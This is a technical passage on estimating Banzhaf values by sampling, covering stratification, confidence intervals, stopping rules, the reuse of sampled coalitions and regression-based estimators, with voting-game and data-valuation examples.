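If a player has value β, the probability that k draws contain no swing is (1 − β)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for β gives an upper limit of about 3/k at 95% confidence. For 3,506 draws with no swing, this limit is about 0.00086. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of about 0.023 for the same sample, 27 times higher.

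No number of random draws can bring this limit to zero. The smallest positive value a player can have in a monotone simple game with m players is 1/2^(m−1), which occurs when the player has a single swing. Getting 3/k below that value takes more than 3 × 2^(m−1) draws, which is more than three times the number of coalitions to check. Observing one swing proves that a player has power, but observing none in any feasible sample cannot rule out a very small amount of power.

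Proving that a player has no swings requires either an argument about the rules, such as the one about even weights for Luxembourg, or a complete search. In weighted voting games, deciding whether a player has any power is computationally hard in general.

In a game that is not monotone, a training example can have a Banzhaf value of exactly 0 because it helps some coalitions as much as it harms others. The sample will then contain many nonzero contributions, and their average will be close to 0 whether the true value is 0 or merely small.

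### Sampling each coalition size separately

A user can often reduce the variance by grouping coalitions by size and sampling within each group. Statisticians call the groups strata. Let w_s be the probability that a coin-toss coalition of the other players has s members, β_s the average marginal contribution to coalitions of that size, and σ_s² the variance of those contributions. The Banzhaf value is the sum of w_s β_s over all sizes. The law of total variance splits the variance into two parts:

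Var(X) = Σ w_s σ_s² + Σ w_s (β_s − β)².

The left sum is the variation among coalitions of the same size, and the right sum is the variation between sizes. If each size gets its proportional share of the draws, w_s k, the variance of the estimate is

Σ w_s² σ_s² / (w_s k) = Σ w_s σ_s² / k.

Proportional stratification removes the variation between coalition sizes from the estimator's variance, so it is never worse than plain sampling, apart from the effect of rounding each size's share to a whole number of draws.

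In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], stratifying by coalition size reduces variance much more for player A than for player D. A swings no coalitions of size 0 or 3, two of the three coalitions of size 1, and all three of size 2. Only size 1 has variance within it, so stratifying reduces A's variance from 15/64 to 1/12, or by 64%. For D, which has a single swing, the reduction is only 24%.

In majority voting with equal weights, stratification removes the variance completely. Each of the 101 voters swings every coalition of 50 others and no coalition of any other size. One draw from each size therefore gives β_50 = 1 and zero for every other size, so the estimate equals the exact value, w_50. Plain sampling needed 116,000 draws to come within about 1%.

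Stratifying by coalition size gains little when size is a poor predictor of whether a coalition is a swing. Suppose that three voters decide by majority while another hundred players have no power. Each of the three has a value of 1/2, because it swings a coalition that contains exactly one of the other two. About half the coalitions of each typical size meet this condition, so stratification lowers the variance by 0.02%.

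Most of the research on stratified sampling is about the Shapley value, where coalition size matters more. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this research from Maleki and colleagues through Castro and colleagues in 2017 and Burgess and colleagues in 2021. With 1,000 training examples, about 95% of coin-toss coalitions have between 468 and 531 members, while the Shapley value spreads its weight evenly over all sizes. If a model's accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of data, an example's average contribution probably changes little over that interval, so stratifying by size would remove little variance.

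For a given total number of draws, the variance is smallest when each stratum's draws are proportional to w_s σ_s. This rule, called Neyman allocation, can give a lower variance than proportional shares. Since σ_s is not known in advance, *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes adaptive schemes that estimate it during sampling and shift the remaining draws accordingly.

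Neither rule would send draws to the only swing in the unanimity game. Its share of a million draws is 0.002, and an adaptive scheme that has not yet found a swing has no information that would direct draws there. Evaluating every coalition in the small strata solves this. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) does so for every stratum with at most 100 coalitions, as part of a method for a different value that gives more weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. For 30 players this means only 60 coalitions per player, those of size 0, 1, 28 and 29. They include the single swing, and the estimate for every other stratum is correctly zero.

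This works only because all 30 players are needed. If 30 particular players out of 60 must agree, the swings are spread over coalitions of 29 to 59 members. Most of these swings are in strata far too large to list, and random sampling would almost never find one.

A user can toss coins as usual and stratify afterwards by grouping the results by coalition size, averaging within each size, and combining the averages with the known weights w_s. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* describes two Shapley estimators, OFA and Stratified SVARM, that average in this way within groups defined by a coalition's size and whether it contains the player.

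Coalition sizes that never come up can usually be left out, which introduces a small bias. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) points out that opendataval, a data valuation package, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default. With 100 examples, sizes 0 to 4 carry 5% of the weight in the Shapley value, but less than one part in 10^22 in the Banzhaf value.

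### Intervals from the sample variance

The simplest error estimate replaces the unknown Var(X) with the sample variance s² and gives the interval β̂ ± z s/√k. In a simple game, this is the Wald interval, and s² is nearly β̂(1 − β̂). As Jiang and Hickernell note, it performs poorly when the sample is small or β is close to 0 or 1. If the sample contains no swing, s is 0 and the interval has zero width.

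Two other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every value of β that lies within z standard errors of the observed share, using the standard error that this β would produce. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every β under which the observed number of swings would not be improbably high or low. It comes from the binomial distribution itself, so its guarantee is exact for any k fixed in advance. With 5 swings in 1,000 draws, the 95% intervals are:

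- Wald: 0.0006 to 0.0094
- Wilson: 0.0021 to 0.0117
- Clopper–Pearson: 0.0016 to 0.0116

Both endpoints of the Wald interval are too low. There is little reason to use it for a simple game, since standard statistical software computes the other two intervals.

In other games the contributions are not binomial, and a guaranteed interval needs an inequality that uses the variance. If the variance is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives k = Var(X)/(δε²), as Maleki and colleagues show, but the factor 1/δ makes it expensive. Bennett's inequality combines the variance with the range. If the variance is unknown, the empirical Bernstein bound puts the sample variance in its place. In the version of Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, for draws between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the average by more than

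√(2s² ln(2/δ) / k) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(k − 1))

with probability at most δ. Using δ/2 for each side gives a two-sided interval, and for a range R the last term is multiplied by R. When s is 0, only that term remains and the interval shrinks as 1/k instead of 1/√k.

The table gives the number of draws needed for ε = δ = 0.025 in a monotone simple game, assuming for the empirical bound that the sample variance equals the true variance.

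| Method | Needs to know | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range | 3,506 | 3,506 | 3,506 |
| Chebyshev | variance | 16,000 | 5,760 | 634 |
| Bennett | range and variance | 3,620 | 1,380 | 242 |
| Empirical Bernstein | range | 4,960 | 2,310 | 843 |
| Normal approximation | variance | 2,010 | 724 | 80 |

Empirical Bernstein is worse than Hoeffding near β = 0.5 and better for small β, where most players in large games are. The 80 draws in the bottom right corner are too few, because they contain less than one swing on average and the true probability of a miss is 4.7%, nearly twice the target.

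### Stopping rules

Drawing until the confidence interval is narrow enough avoids having to know the variance beforehand, but it can end sampling far too early when swings are rare. Suppose a program estimates the Banzhaf value of the smallest state in the Electoral College and, from the 30th draw on, stops as soon as 1.96 s/√k falls below 0.01. The state's swing probability is about 0.023, so this precision requires about 860 draws. But the probability that the first 30 draws contain no swing is 0.977^30, or about 50%, so about half of all runs stop at the 30th draw and report a value of 0 with an interval of zero width.

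Wu and Kawai (2025) write in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* that the main weakness of rules that monitor the variance continuously is that a run that happens to start with similar values looks more precise than it is. They compared several rules on draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, aiming for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The rule based on the normal approximation used 431 draws on average and was within the tolerance 95.7% of the time. A rule that stops when the running average barely changes used 129 draws and was within the tolerance only 74.3% of the time. One more draw cannot move the average of k zeros and ones by more than about 1/k, so a running average levels off whether or not it is close to the true value.

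The good result for the normal rule does not hold for rare swings. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, while the marginal contributions of a player with β = 0.023 have a skewness above 6, and a first sample of 30 is far too small for such a player.

A safer design uses a pilot sample to estimate the variance and set the size of a second, independent sample, then computes the estimate from the second sample alone. Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling*, make this rigorous for users who can state an upper bound on the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare extreme values. In a simple game the kurtosis is 1/(β(1 − β)) − 3, so to bound it the user must already know a limit on how close β is to 0 or 1, and hence on how rare swings are.

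Wu and Kawai recall a classical result that no stopping rule can guarantee a fixed error for every distribution with a finite mean, so some further knowledge of the distribution is needed. For example, if one coalition in 2^29 gives a contribution of 2^29, it adds 1 to the player's Banzhaf value, but almost no sample will contain it.

With a known range, a stopping rule can safely check after every draw. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, divide δ among all the checks, giving later ones smaller shares, so that by the union bound every interval holds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm stops when the intervals imply that the relative error is within the tolerance r. For draws of 0 or 1, it needs on the order of 1/(r²β) draws, up to logarithmic factors, while a similar rule based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 1/(r²β²). In tests of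 both rules on probabilities from 0.99 down to 0.01, with r = δ = 0.1, the savings grew as the probability fell, and every estimate was within the tolerance.

This guarantee holds only if the mean is not zero. For a player without power, the lower limit never rises above zero and the algorithm runs forever. Inverse binomial sampling, another rule in Wu and Kawai's review, also runs forever for such a player, because it draws until it has found a fixed number N of swings. It then estimates β as (N − 1)/k. A program that uses either rule therefore needs a maximum number of draws. If it reaches the maximum without finding a swing, it is sensible to report the upper limit of about 3/k.

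### Errors in the normalized index

The normalized index is a ratio, b_i = β_i / B, where B is the sum of all the players' values. If e_j is the error in player j's estimate, then for small errors the error in b_i is approximately

[(1 − b_i) e_i − b_i Σ e_j] / B, where the sum runs over the other players.

An overestimate of player i raises the index, and an overestimate of anyone else lowers it. With separate sampling the errors are independent, so the variance of the estimated index is approximately

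[(1 − b_i)² Var(β̂_i) + b_i² Σ Var(β̂_j)] / B².

With 100 draws per player in the four-player game, A's normalized index of 0.417 has a standard error of 0.028, or 6.8%, while A's absolute value has a relative standard error of 7.7%. Dividing by the total slightly reduces the relative error in this game because A's own estimate is part of the total, so some of its error cancels. D's relative standard error is 25% for the normalized index and 26% for the absolute value. In a game with many similar players, the errors in the total largely average out, so the relative error of each index is close to that of the player's own estimate.

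A relative error guarantee for the absolute Banzhaf values also bounds the error in the index. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 ± r of the truth, the estimated index is between (1 − r)/(1 + r) and (1 + r)/(1 − r) times its true value, so a 5% error in the values can become an error of about 10% in the index. Additive guarantees give a weaker bound on the index, because m errors of up to ε can add up to mε in the total B. With 51 players and ε = 0.025, the total could be off by 1.275, which may be a large part of B.

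The estimated index is also slightly biased, even though its numerator and denominator are not. In the four-player example, the bias for A is about 0.0005 with 100 draws per player, roughly 1/60 of the standard error. The bias shrinks as 1/k, faster than the standard error, so it rarely matters in reasonably large samples. In very small samples, the index may be undefined. With one draw per player, all four estimates are 0 in 13% of cases, which makes the ratio 0/0.

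Rare swings cause the same failure even in large samples. If 30 players must agree unanimously, each has a normalized index of 1/30 by symmetry, but a million draws per player will almost always give 30 estimates of zero. In games that are not monotone, positive and negative values can nearly cancel in the total B, so a small error in B can greatly change the index or reverse its sign.

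## Reusing each sampled coalition for every player

Separate sampling spends two evaluations on a marginal contribution that improves one player's estimate and no one else's. With 500 training examples, a single draw per example already takes 1,000 training runs. In *Data Banzhaf*, Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed an estimator that uses every evaluation for all m players at once, which they call maximum sample reuse (MSR). It relies on the fact that β_i is the average worth of the coalitions that contain i minus the average worth of those that do not. The procedure is:

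1. Toss a fair coin for each of the m players to form a coalition S, and evaluate v(S).
2. Repeat until there are T coalitions.
3. For each player i, average the worth of the sampled coalitions that contain i, average the worth of those that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. If one of the two groups is empty, set the estimate to 0.

In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], six rounds might produce the winning coalitions {A, B}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, D} and {B, C, D}, and the losing coalitions {C, D} and {B}.

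| Player | Mean worth with the player | Mean worth without | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.625 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.375 |
| D | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Six evaluations give a rough estimate for all four players, whereas separate sampling needs eight just to give each player one draw. The estimates can fall outside the range of the true values, because coalitions with a player also differ in their other members from coalitions without that player. If the sample were only {A, B} and {D}, the estimate for D would be −1, although no player can have a negative value in this game.

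### Why fair coins make reuse simple

Each player joins a sampled coalition S by an independent fair coin flip, so whether player i is in S does not affect who else is. The sampled coalitions that contain i are therefore a uniform sample of all coalitions with i, and the rest are a uniform sample of all coalitions without i. This holds for every player, so the same sample can be used for all of them, and each coalition counts equally.

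The Shapley value does not allow this. With three players, it weights a player's marginal contribution to the empty coalition by 1/3, to each single other player by 1/6, and to the pair of other players by 1/3. Suppose some sampling distribution made the difference between the two group means equal to the Shapley value, and let a be the probability that a given player is in the coalition. Because the coalition {B} contains B but not A, its probability must be a × 1/3 for B's estimate to be right and (1 − a) × 1/6 for A's, so a = 1/3. The same calculation for {B, C} gives a × 1/6 = (1 − a) × 1/3, so a = 2/3, and no distribution can satisfy both.

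*Data Banzhaf* gives a general version of this argument. Each sample can be reused for every player only if the weights change by the same factor with each additional member. Among the values then in use for data valuation, only the Banzhaf value met this condition. Weighted Banzhaf values, in which every player joins with some fixed probability w other than 1/2, also meet it, and the same procedure works for them with biased coins.

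For other values, a user can still draw coalitions by tossing fair coins and correct the weights afterwards, but the corrections can be very large. With 24 players, the Shapley value gives the empty coalition about 350,000 times the weight that coin tosses do. When this coalition is drawn, the user has to multiply its worth by that factor, and the estimate jumps.

Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoid such factors. Their OFA estimator keeps a separate average for each combination of player, coalition size, and whether the coalition contains the player. It combines these averages using the weights of whichever value the user wants, and none of the weights exceeds 1. For a fixed accuracy, it needs on the order of m log m evaluations to estimate the Shapley value, whereas the best earlier guarantee required m (log m)². It needs more memory, however, because the number of averages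 grows as m².

Li and Yu also compared ten estimators on a game with 24 images as players, where v was the loss of a small neural network trained on the chosen images. For the Banzhaf value, simple reuse with two group means did best. It beat both a method that averages marginal contributions separately by coalition size and a method that reuses every coalition but needs large correction factors.

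### A guarantee for all players at once

Suppose that v lies between 0 and 1 and that we want all m estimates to be within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. *Data Banzhaf* proves that reuse needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(m/δ) evaluations. Sampling separately for each player needs on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ), which is m times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to reuse because the sizes of the two groups are random. The number T_i of sampled coalitions that contain i follows a binomial distribution with mean T/2. The proof gets around this by comparing the estimate β̂_i with a plainer one, β̃_i, which divides both sums by T/2 whatever the actual group sizes are:

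β̃_i = (1/T) × Σ ±2v(S), with a plus sign if S contains i and a minus sign if it does not.

This is an ordinary average of T independent draws between −2 and 2, with mean β_i, so it misses by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−Tt²/8). Since v is at most 1, the two estimates differ by at most (4/T) × |T_i − T/2|. By Hoeffding's inequality for coin tosses, T_i is off its mean by Tε/8 or more with probability at most 2e^(−Tε²/32). Otherwise the two estimates are within ε/2 of each other, and β̂_i can miss by ε only if β̃_i misses by ε/2. Adding up the probabilities gives at most 5e^(−Tε²/32) for one player, and the union bound over m players gives

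T ≥ 32 ln(5m/δ) / ε².

For the 51 players of the Electoral College with ε = δ = 0.025, this comes to about 473,000 evaluations. Separate sampling takes up to 678,504, two for each of its 339,252 draws. The saving is far smaller than a factor of 51 because the constant 32 is loose. A better one comes from subtracting 1/2 from v, which changes no Banzhaf value, and using the plainer estimate. The draws then lie between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality requires

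T ≥ 2 ln(2m/δ) / ε²,

or 26,605 evaluations for all 51 players together. Separate sampling in a monotone simple game needs m/2 times as many.

*Data Banzhaf* gives a constant for separate sampling that is too small for general games. Its proof notes that marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, a range of width 2, but then applies the inequality for a range of width 1. The correct number of draws is four times larger, with the same order of growth. The paper also shows that noise in v adds a small error to the guarantee, and that every estimator needs at least on the order of 1/ε evaluations.

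For the Euclidean error, the square root of the sum of all players' squared errors, *Data Banzhaf* gives a bound of order (m/ε²) log(m/δ) evaluations with reuse and m times that with separate sampling. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, remove the log m for the plainer estimate. The logarithm came from bounding each player's error separately and adding up the probabilities. They instead bound all the errors together as one vector, and find that 16m ln(2/δ)/ε² evaluations are enough if v lies between −1 and 1.

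### The variance of the two methods

All of these bounds cover the worst game within the stated range. The variance gives the typical error in a particular game.

With separate sampling, T evaluations split over m players leave T/(2m) draws for each, so the variance of player i's estimate is

2m Var(X_i) / T,

where X_i is the player's marginal contribution to a random coalition. This ignores the evaluations that a user can skip in a monotone simple game.

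For the plainer form of reuse, the square of each draw is 4v(S)² and its mean is β_i, so the variance is

(4E[v²] − β_i²) / T,

where E[v²] is the average of v(S)² over all coalitions. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derive a general formula for any way of sampling coalitions, and this is the special case for fair coins.

Reuse with group means has a smaller variance. Each group contains about T/2 coalitions, so the variance is about 2/T times the sum of the variances of v within the two groups. The group means differ by β_i, and this difference accounts for β_i²/4 of the total variance of v. What remains is the average variance within the groups, and the result is approximately

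(4Var(v) − β_i²) / T.

In the four-player game, 7 of the 16 coalitions win, so E[v²] is 7/16 and Var(v) is 63/256. The table gives each variance multiplied by T.

| Player | Separate sampling | Reuse, plain | Reuse, group means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.875 | 1.359 | 0.594 |
| B | 1.875 | 1.609 | 0.844 |
| C | 1.875 | 1.609 | 0.844 |
| D | 0.875 | 1.734 | 0.969 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 6.313 | 3.25 |

Group means have half the total variance of separate sampling, although separate sampling is slightly better for D, whose marginal contributions are nearly always 0. The advantage of group means grows with the number of voters. In the majority vote with 101 voters, the variance of each voter's estimate is 14.8/T with separate sampling and 0.99/T with group means. Estimating all 101 values with a relative standard error of 1% takes about 23 million evaluations with separate sampling and 1.6 million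 with group means.

The plain version is risky because adding a constant to v changes its variance. If every coalition in the four-player game were worth 10 more, no Banzhaf value would change, but the variance of the plain estimate for A would rise from 1.359/T to about 436/T. The group-means estimate would not change, because the constant cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

Li and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a constant from v, and they show that the best constant is the average worth of all coalitions. Their algorithm estimates this average from the same sample, which adds an error that shrinks as 1/T². For the Banzhaf value, the result equals the group-mean estimate multiplied by 4a(1 − a), where a is the share of sampled coalitions that contain the player. This factor is close to 1 in any sample of reasonable size.

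Li and colleagues raise the puzzle that researchers have usually proved their bounds for unbiased estimates like the plain one, yet slightly biased estimates often do much better in practice. The group-mean estimate is biased only because it is set to 0 when a group is empty, which happens in about two in a million samples of 20 coalitions. Its variance is lower than the plain estimate's by 4E[v]²/T, where E[v] is the average worth.

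Another possible improvement is to evaluate the complement of every sampled coalition as well, so that each player is in exactly half of the sample. Li and colleagues show that this gives a lower total variance than group means only if 4m Cov(v(S), v(complement of S)) + Σβ_i² is positive. The covariance is negative if a coalition tends to be worth less when its complement is worth more, which is common when adding players tends to raise a coalition's value. In the four-player game, two complementary coalitions can never both win, and pairing raises A's variance from 0.594/T to 0.969/T.

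### Sharing marginal contributions

Separate sampling can also reuse evaluations across players. A user can draw one coalition S from all 2^m and evaluate it along with the m coalitions that differ from it by one player. This gives every player a marginal contribution for m + 1 evaluations instead of 2m. The variance is then (m + 1) Var(X_i)/T, about half as large as before. The draws for different players are no longer independent, but the union bound still holds.

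In a weighted voting game, checking whether each player is critical in every sampled coalition is far better than comparing group means. Once the program has added up the weights in S, each check takes one addition or subtraction and one comparison. The North Carolina program for the Electoral College worked this way. With the same number of sampled coalitions, group means would have a variance about three times larger for the biggest state and more than forty times larger for the smallest. The kind of reuse in *Data Banzhaf* is for games in which each evaluation takes a lot of computation and knowing v(S) doesn't make v(S with i) easier to compute.

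### When reuse loses

In a game where each of ten players adds exactly 1 to any coalition, every marginal contribution is 1, and so is every Banzhaf value. Separate sampling is therefore exact after one draw per player, which takes 20 evaluations. With reuse, the coalitions that contain player i and those that don't also differ in how many of the other nine players they contain. Because this number varies from sample to sample, each estimate still has a standard error of about 0.7 after 20 evaluations.

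In an additive game, where each player adds a fixed amount, the variance of a player's group-means estimate is the sum of the other players' squared values divided by T. Reusing coalitions therefore adds noise from all the other players to each player's estimate. Pairing coalitions with their complements doubles the variance.

Reuse has the same weakness for null players. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, Luxembourg's marginal contribution is 0 for every coalition, so separate sampling always gives exactly 0. Of the 32 coalitions of the other five members, 7 win, so v has a variance of 0.17. With 10,000 evaluations, the reuse estimate for Luxembourg has a standard error of about 0.008 and is almost never exactly 0.

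How much the marginal contributions vary compared with their size decides which method is better overall. Let

r = ΣVar(X_i) / Σβ_i²,

with both sums over all players. Every game is a constant plus an additive part, in which each player adds its Banzhaf value, plus interactions between two or more players. The additive part contributes Σβ_i²/4 to the variance of v. Each interaction involves at least two players and shows up in the marginal contributions of all of them, so the interactions can contribute at most ΣVar(X_i)/8. Putting these limits into the variance formulas gives a simple rule for the total over all players:

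- If r is below (1 − 1/m)/2, separate sampling has the smaller variance.
- If r is above 2(1 − 1/m)/3, reuse with group means has the smaller variance.

In between, which method does better depends on how many players the interactions involve. The four-player game has r = 1.18, so reuse does better. In a monotone simple game, r is at least 2/3 whenever no player's Banzhaf value exceeds 0.6, so reuse nearly always has the lower total. Reuse has a large advantage when training data is redundant. For a game consisting of one cluster of eleven interchangeable examples, r is 1,023 and reuse needs about one eleventh as many evaluations.

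The same trade-off arises with the Shapley value. An estimator based on group testing, a technique for sharing each test among many items, has a better theoretical bound than averaging marginal contributions over random orderings. But *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023), also by Wang and Jia, reports that several later studies found no visible advantage in practice. It explains that random orderings sample marginal contributions directly, which keeps the variance low when there are few players.

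### Two experiments with opposite results

Two published comparisons of reuse and separate sampling seem to contradict each other. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia tested the methods on ten training examples, few enough to compute the exact Banzhaf values. They drew the examples from a two-dimensional normal distribution and labelled each by the sign of the sum of its coordinates. A coalition's worth was the test accuracy of a logistic regression trained on it, about 80% for all ten examples. For the one example they plot, the reuse estimate approached the true value much faster than separate sampling and varied much less over five runs.

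Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Kernel Banzhaf*. Their players were the input features of decision-tree models. A special algorithm computes exact Banzhaf values for these models, even with hundreds of features. Each method had 20 evaluations per player, enough for ten draws per player with separate sampling. The table gives the median relative squared error (the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values) over 50 runs. The last column gives (1 − 1/m)/20, the error that the variance formula predicts for reuse in an additive game.

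| Data set | Features | Separate sampling | Reuse | Reuse, additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.044 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.046 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.047 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.048 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.049 |
| BRCA | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.050 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.050 |
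| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.050 |

Separate sampling had a smaller error than reuse on all eight data sets. Reuse would need about four times as many evaluations to match it on Adult, and about 26 times as many on NHANES. A regression method that Liu and colleagues introduced in the same paper beat both on every data set.

The errors of reuse are almost the same on every data set and close to the additive prediction. These games must therefore be nearly additive, with most of the error in each feature's estimate coming from the other features. The errors of separate sampling also support this. With ten draws per player, its expected relative squared error is r/10, so the medians suggest values of r between about 0.02 and 0.17. These are all well below 1/2, and separate sampling must be more accurate than reuse whenever r is below 1/2.

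In Liu and colleagues' tests, reuse did poorly because v varies a lot from coalition to coalition while the marginal contributions hardly vary. They attribute the poor performance instead to v being generally much larger than the differences in v between neighbouring coalitions. That is a good reason to avoid plain reuse, but they tested reuse with group means, which the level of v does not affect. Their measure of how far v is from an additive function with no constant term had a median of around 100 on the data sets small enough to compute it. By the variance formula, plain reuse would then have had a relative squared error of about 5, roughly a hundred times what they observed with group means.

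In the ten-point experiment, r is probably large. A random coalition drawn from ten points has about five members, and adding a sixth can shift the decision boundary of a logistic regression either way, so an example's average contribution is small compared with its spread. The same reasoning fits Li and Yu's game with 24 images, where reuse also did better. Redundancy and erratic effects are common in training data, whereas a feature in a tree model often moves the prediction by a similar amount whatever the other features are. But a model with strong interactions between its features can also have a large r.

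Liu and colleagues say of the earlier result that faster convergence does not always mean better accuracy. But the variance of both methods falls as 1/T, so neither converges faster in the long run, and the ratio of their errors is roughly constant. The factor of m in the theoretical bounds does not contradict the result, because it compares the methods on their respective worst-case games, and a nearly additive game is far from the worst case for separate sampling.

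*Data Banzhaf* reports a second test on 500 images of handwritten digits, too many for exact values. The test measures how well the ranking of the examples agrees with the ranking after 1,000 further samples, which doesn't show whether the ranking is correct. The ranking stabilized much faster with the reuse estimator for the Banzhaf value than with two estimators for the Shapley value. The test also included separate sampling, but Wang and Jia's conclusion compares the reuse estimator only with the two Shapley estimators.

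A user can take a pilot sample to find out which kind of game they have. With ten marginal contributions per player, they can estimate each player's variance and Banzhaf value, and hence r. The squares of the estimated Banzhaf values are too large on average by a tenth of the variance, so the user should subtract that amount before computing r. The pilot takes 280 evaluations for Adult, and if r is small, its draws can be included in the final estimate.

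## Regression and surrogate models that reduce the variance

When the same sampled coalitions are reused for every player, and each player's value is estimated as the difference between the mean worth of coalitions with and without that player, the other players add noise to the estimate. Since the user knows who was in each coalition, they can adjust for B's presence when estimating A's value, as a statistician adjusts for age when comparing two groups of patients. Linear regression makes these adjustments for all the players at once.

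### Banzhaf values as a least-squares fit

Give each coalition S a row of m numbers, with +1/2 for every player in S and −1/2 for every player outside it. The full table has 2^m rows. Now look for weights x_1, …, x_m that bring the weighted sum of each row as close as possible to the coalition's worth, by minimizing

Σ_S [v(S) − Σ_j a_{S,j} x_j]²,

where a_{S,j} is player j's entry in the row of S. Liu and colleagues prove that the minimum is at x_i = β_i, whatever the game.

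The proof depends on the columns being orthogonal. For two different players i and j, the product a_{S,i} a_{S,j} is +1/4 in the half of the coalitions that contain both players or neither, and −1/4 in the other half, so it sums to zero. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to x_i is zero, which means that

Σ_S a_{S,i} v(S) = Σ_j x_j Σ_S a_{S,i} a_{S,j}.

On the right only the term with j = i survives, and it equals x_i × 2^m/4. Therefore

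x_i = (4/2^m) Σ_S a_{S,i} v(S),

which is the average worth of the coalitions with i minus the average worth of those without i, or β_i.

Earlier regression formulas for the Banzhaf value were more limited. One from 1992 covered only monotone simple games, and another from 1998 gave the values only up to an unknown constant.

The fit can include an intercept, a constant added to every row. Each player's column sums to zero over all coalitions, so the intercept equals the average worth and leaves the weights unchanged. In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] the intercept is 7/16. The fitted worth of {A, B} is 7/16 + 5/16 + 3/16 − 3/16 − 1/16 = 11/16, while its true worth is 1, so the residual is 5/16.

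### Fitting a sample of the rows

Kernel Banzhaf, an estimator by Liu and colleagues, solves the same problem on sampled rows. It is modeled on Kernel SHAP, a popular regression method for estimating the Shapley value.

1. Form a coalition by fair coin tosses and add its complement, the coalition of all the other players.
2. Repeat until there are T coalitions, and evaluate them all.
3. Find the weights that minimize the squared error over these T rows. The weights are the estimates.

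Step 3 takes on the order of T × m² arithmetic operations, which is negligible when each evaluation trains or runs a model. But in a weighted voting game, where an evaluation takes about m additions, the regression takes far longer than the evaluations.

The sample size has to be well above the number of players. Liu and colleagues require T to exceed m, but a coalition and its complement have regression rows that are negatives of each other, so sampling in such pairs takes at least 2m evaluations to determine m weights. Samples that barely meet the minimum give poor estimates. The six coalitions that illustrated sample reuse, {A, B}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, D}, {B, C, D}, {C, D} and {B}, are enough to fit four weights and an intercept. The model fits all six exactly, but it gives A, B and C a value of 1 each and D a value of 0. The squared errors of these estimates add up to 0.94, against 0.17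 for group means on the same data.

### The variance that remains

In a large sample, the error in player i's weight is approximately the average of 4a_{S,i} e(S) over the sampled coalitions, where e(S) is the residual of the best additive fit. Since a_{S,i}² = 1/4, the average square of these terms is 4E[e²]. The additive part accounts for Σβ_j²/4 of the variance of v, which leaves E[e²] = Var(v) − Σβ_j²/4. If the fit includes an intercept and the coalitions are independent, the variance of each player's estimate is therefore approximately

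(4Var(v) − Σβ_j²) / T.

The group-means estimator has variance (4Var(v) − β_i²)/T, which subtracts only player i's own squared Banzhaf value. Regression subtracts the squared Banzhaf values of all players. In the four-player game, this reduces the variance to 0.297/T for every player, compared with between 0.594/T and 0.969/T for group means.

The saving depends on how much of the variance of v an additive function explains, which is Σβ_j²/(4Var(v)). Three games show the range:

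- In the four-player game the share is 70%.
- In the majority vote with 101 voters it is 64%. Estimating all the values with a relative standard error of 1% takes about 570,000 evaluations, against 1.6 million with group means.
- In a single cluster of eleven interchangeable training examples it is 0.5%, so regression gains almost nothing. Worth depends only on whether the coalition is empty, and an additive function fits that badly.

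In any game, the total variance of regression over all players is at most a quarter of that of separate sampling, because interactions contribute at most ΣVar(X_i)/8 to the variance of v. It is also never above the total variance of group means, which reuse evaluations across players. Both comparisons assume a large sample. With T evaluations and m weights, the variance is roughly T/(T − m) times the value given by the formula, so it is about 5% higher at 20 evaluations per player and 100% higher at two.

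Regression can still be less accurate than separate sampling for individual players. For Luxembourg in the 1958 Council of Ministers, separate sampling is exact, but regression with 10,000 evaluations has a standard error of about 0.006, a little below the 0.008 of group means. Regression is also no better than separate sampling at finding rare swings. In the unanimity game with 30 players, the fitted weights would almost always be 0.

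### The guarantee and the tests

Liu and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations needed grows almost linearly with the number of players. For any η > 0, on the order of

m log(m/δ) + m/(δη)

evaluations are enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

Σ(β̂_i − β_i)² ≤ η γ Σβ_i².

The factor γ measures how far the game is from additive. It is the sum of squared residuals over all coalitions divided by the sum of squared fitted values. Kernel Banzhaf fits without an intercept, so γ equals (4E[v²] − Σβ_i²)/Σβ_i².

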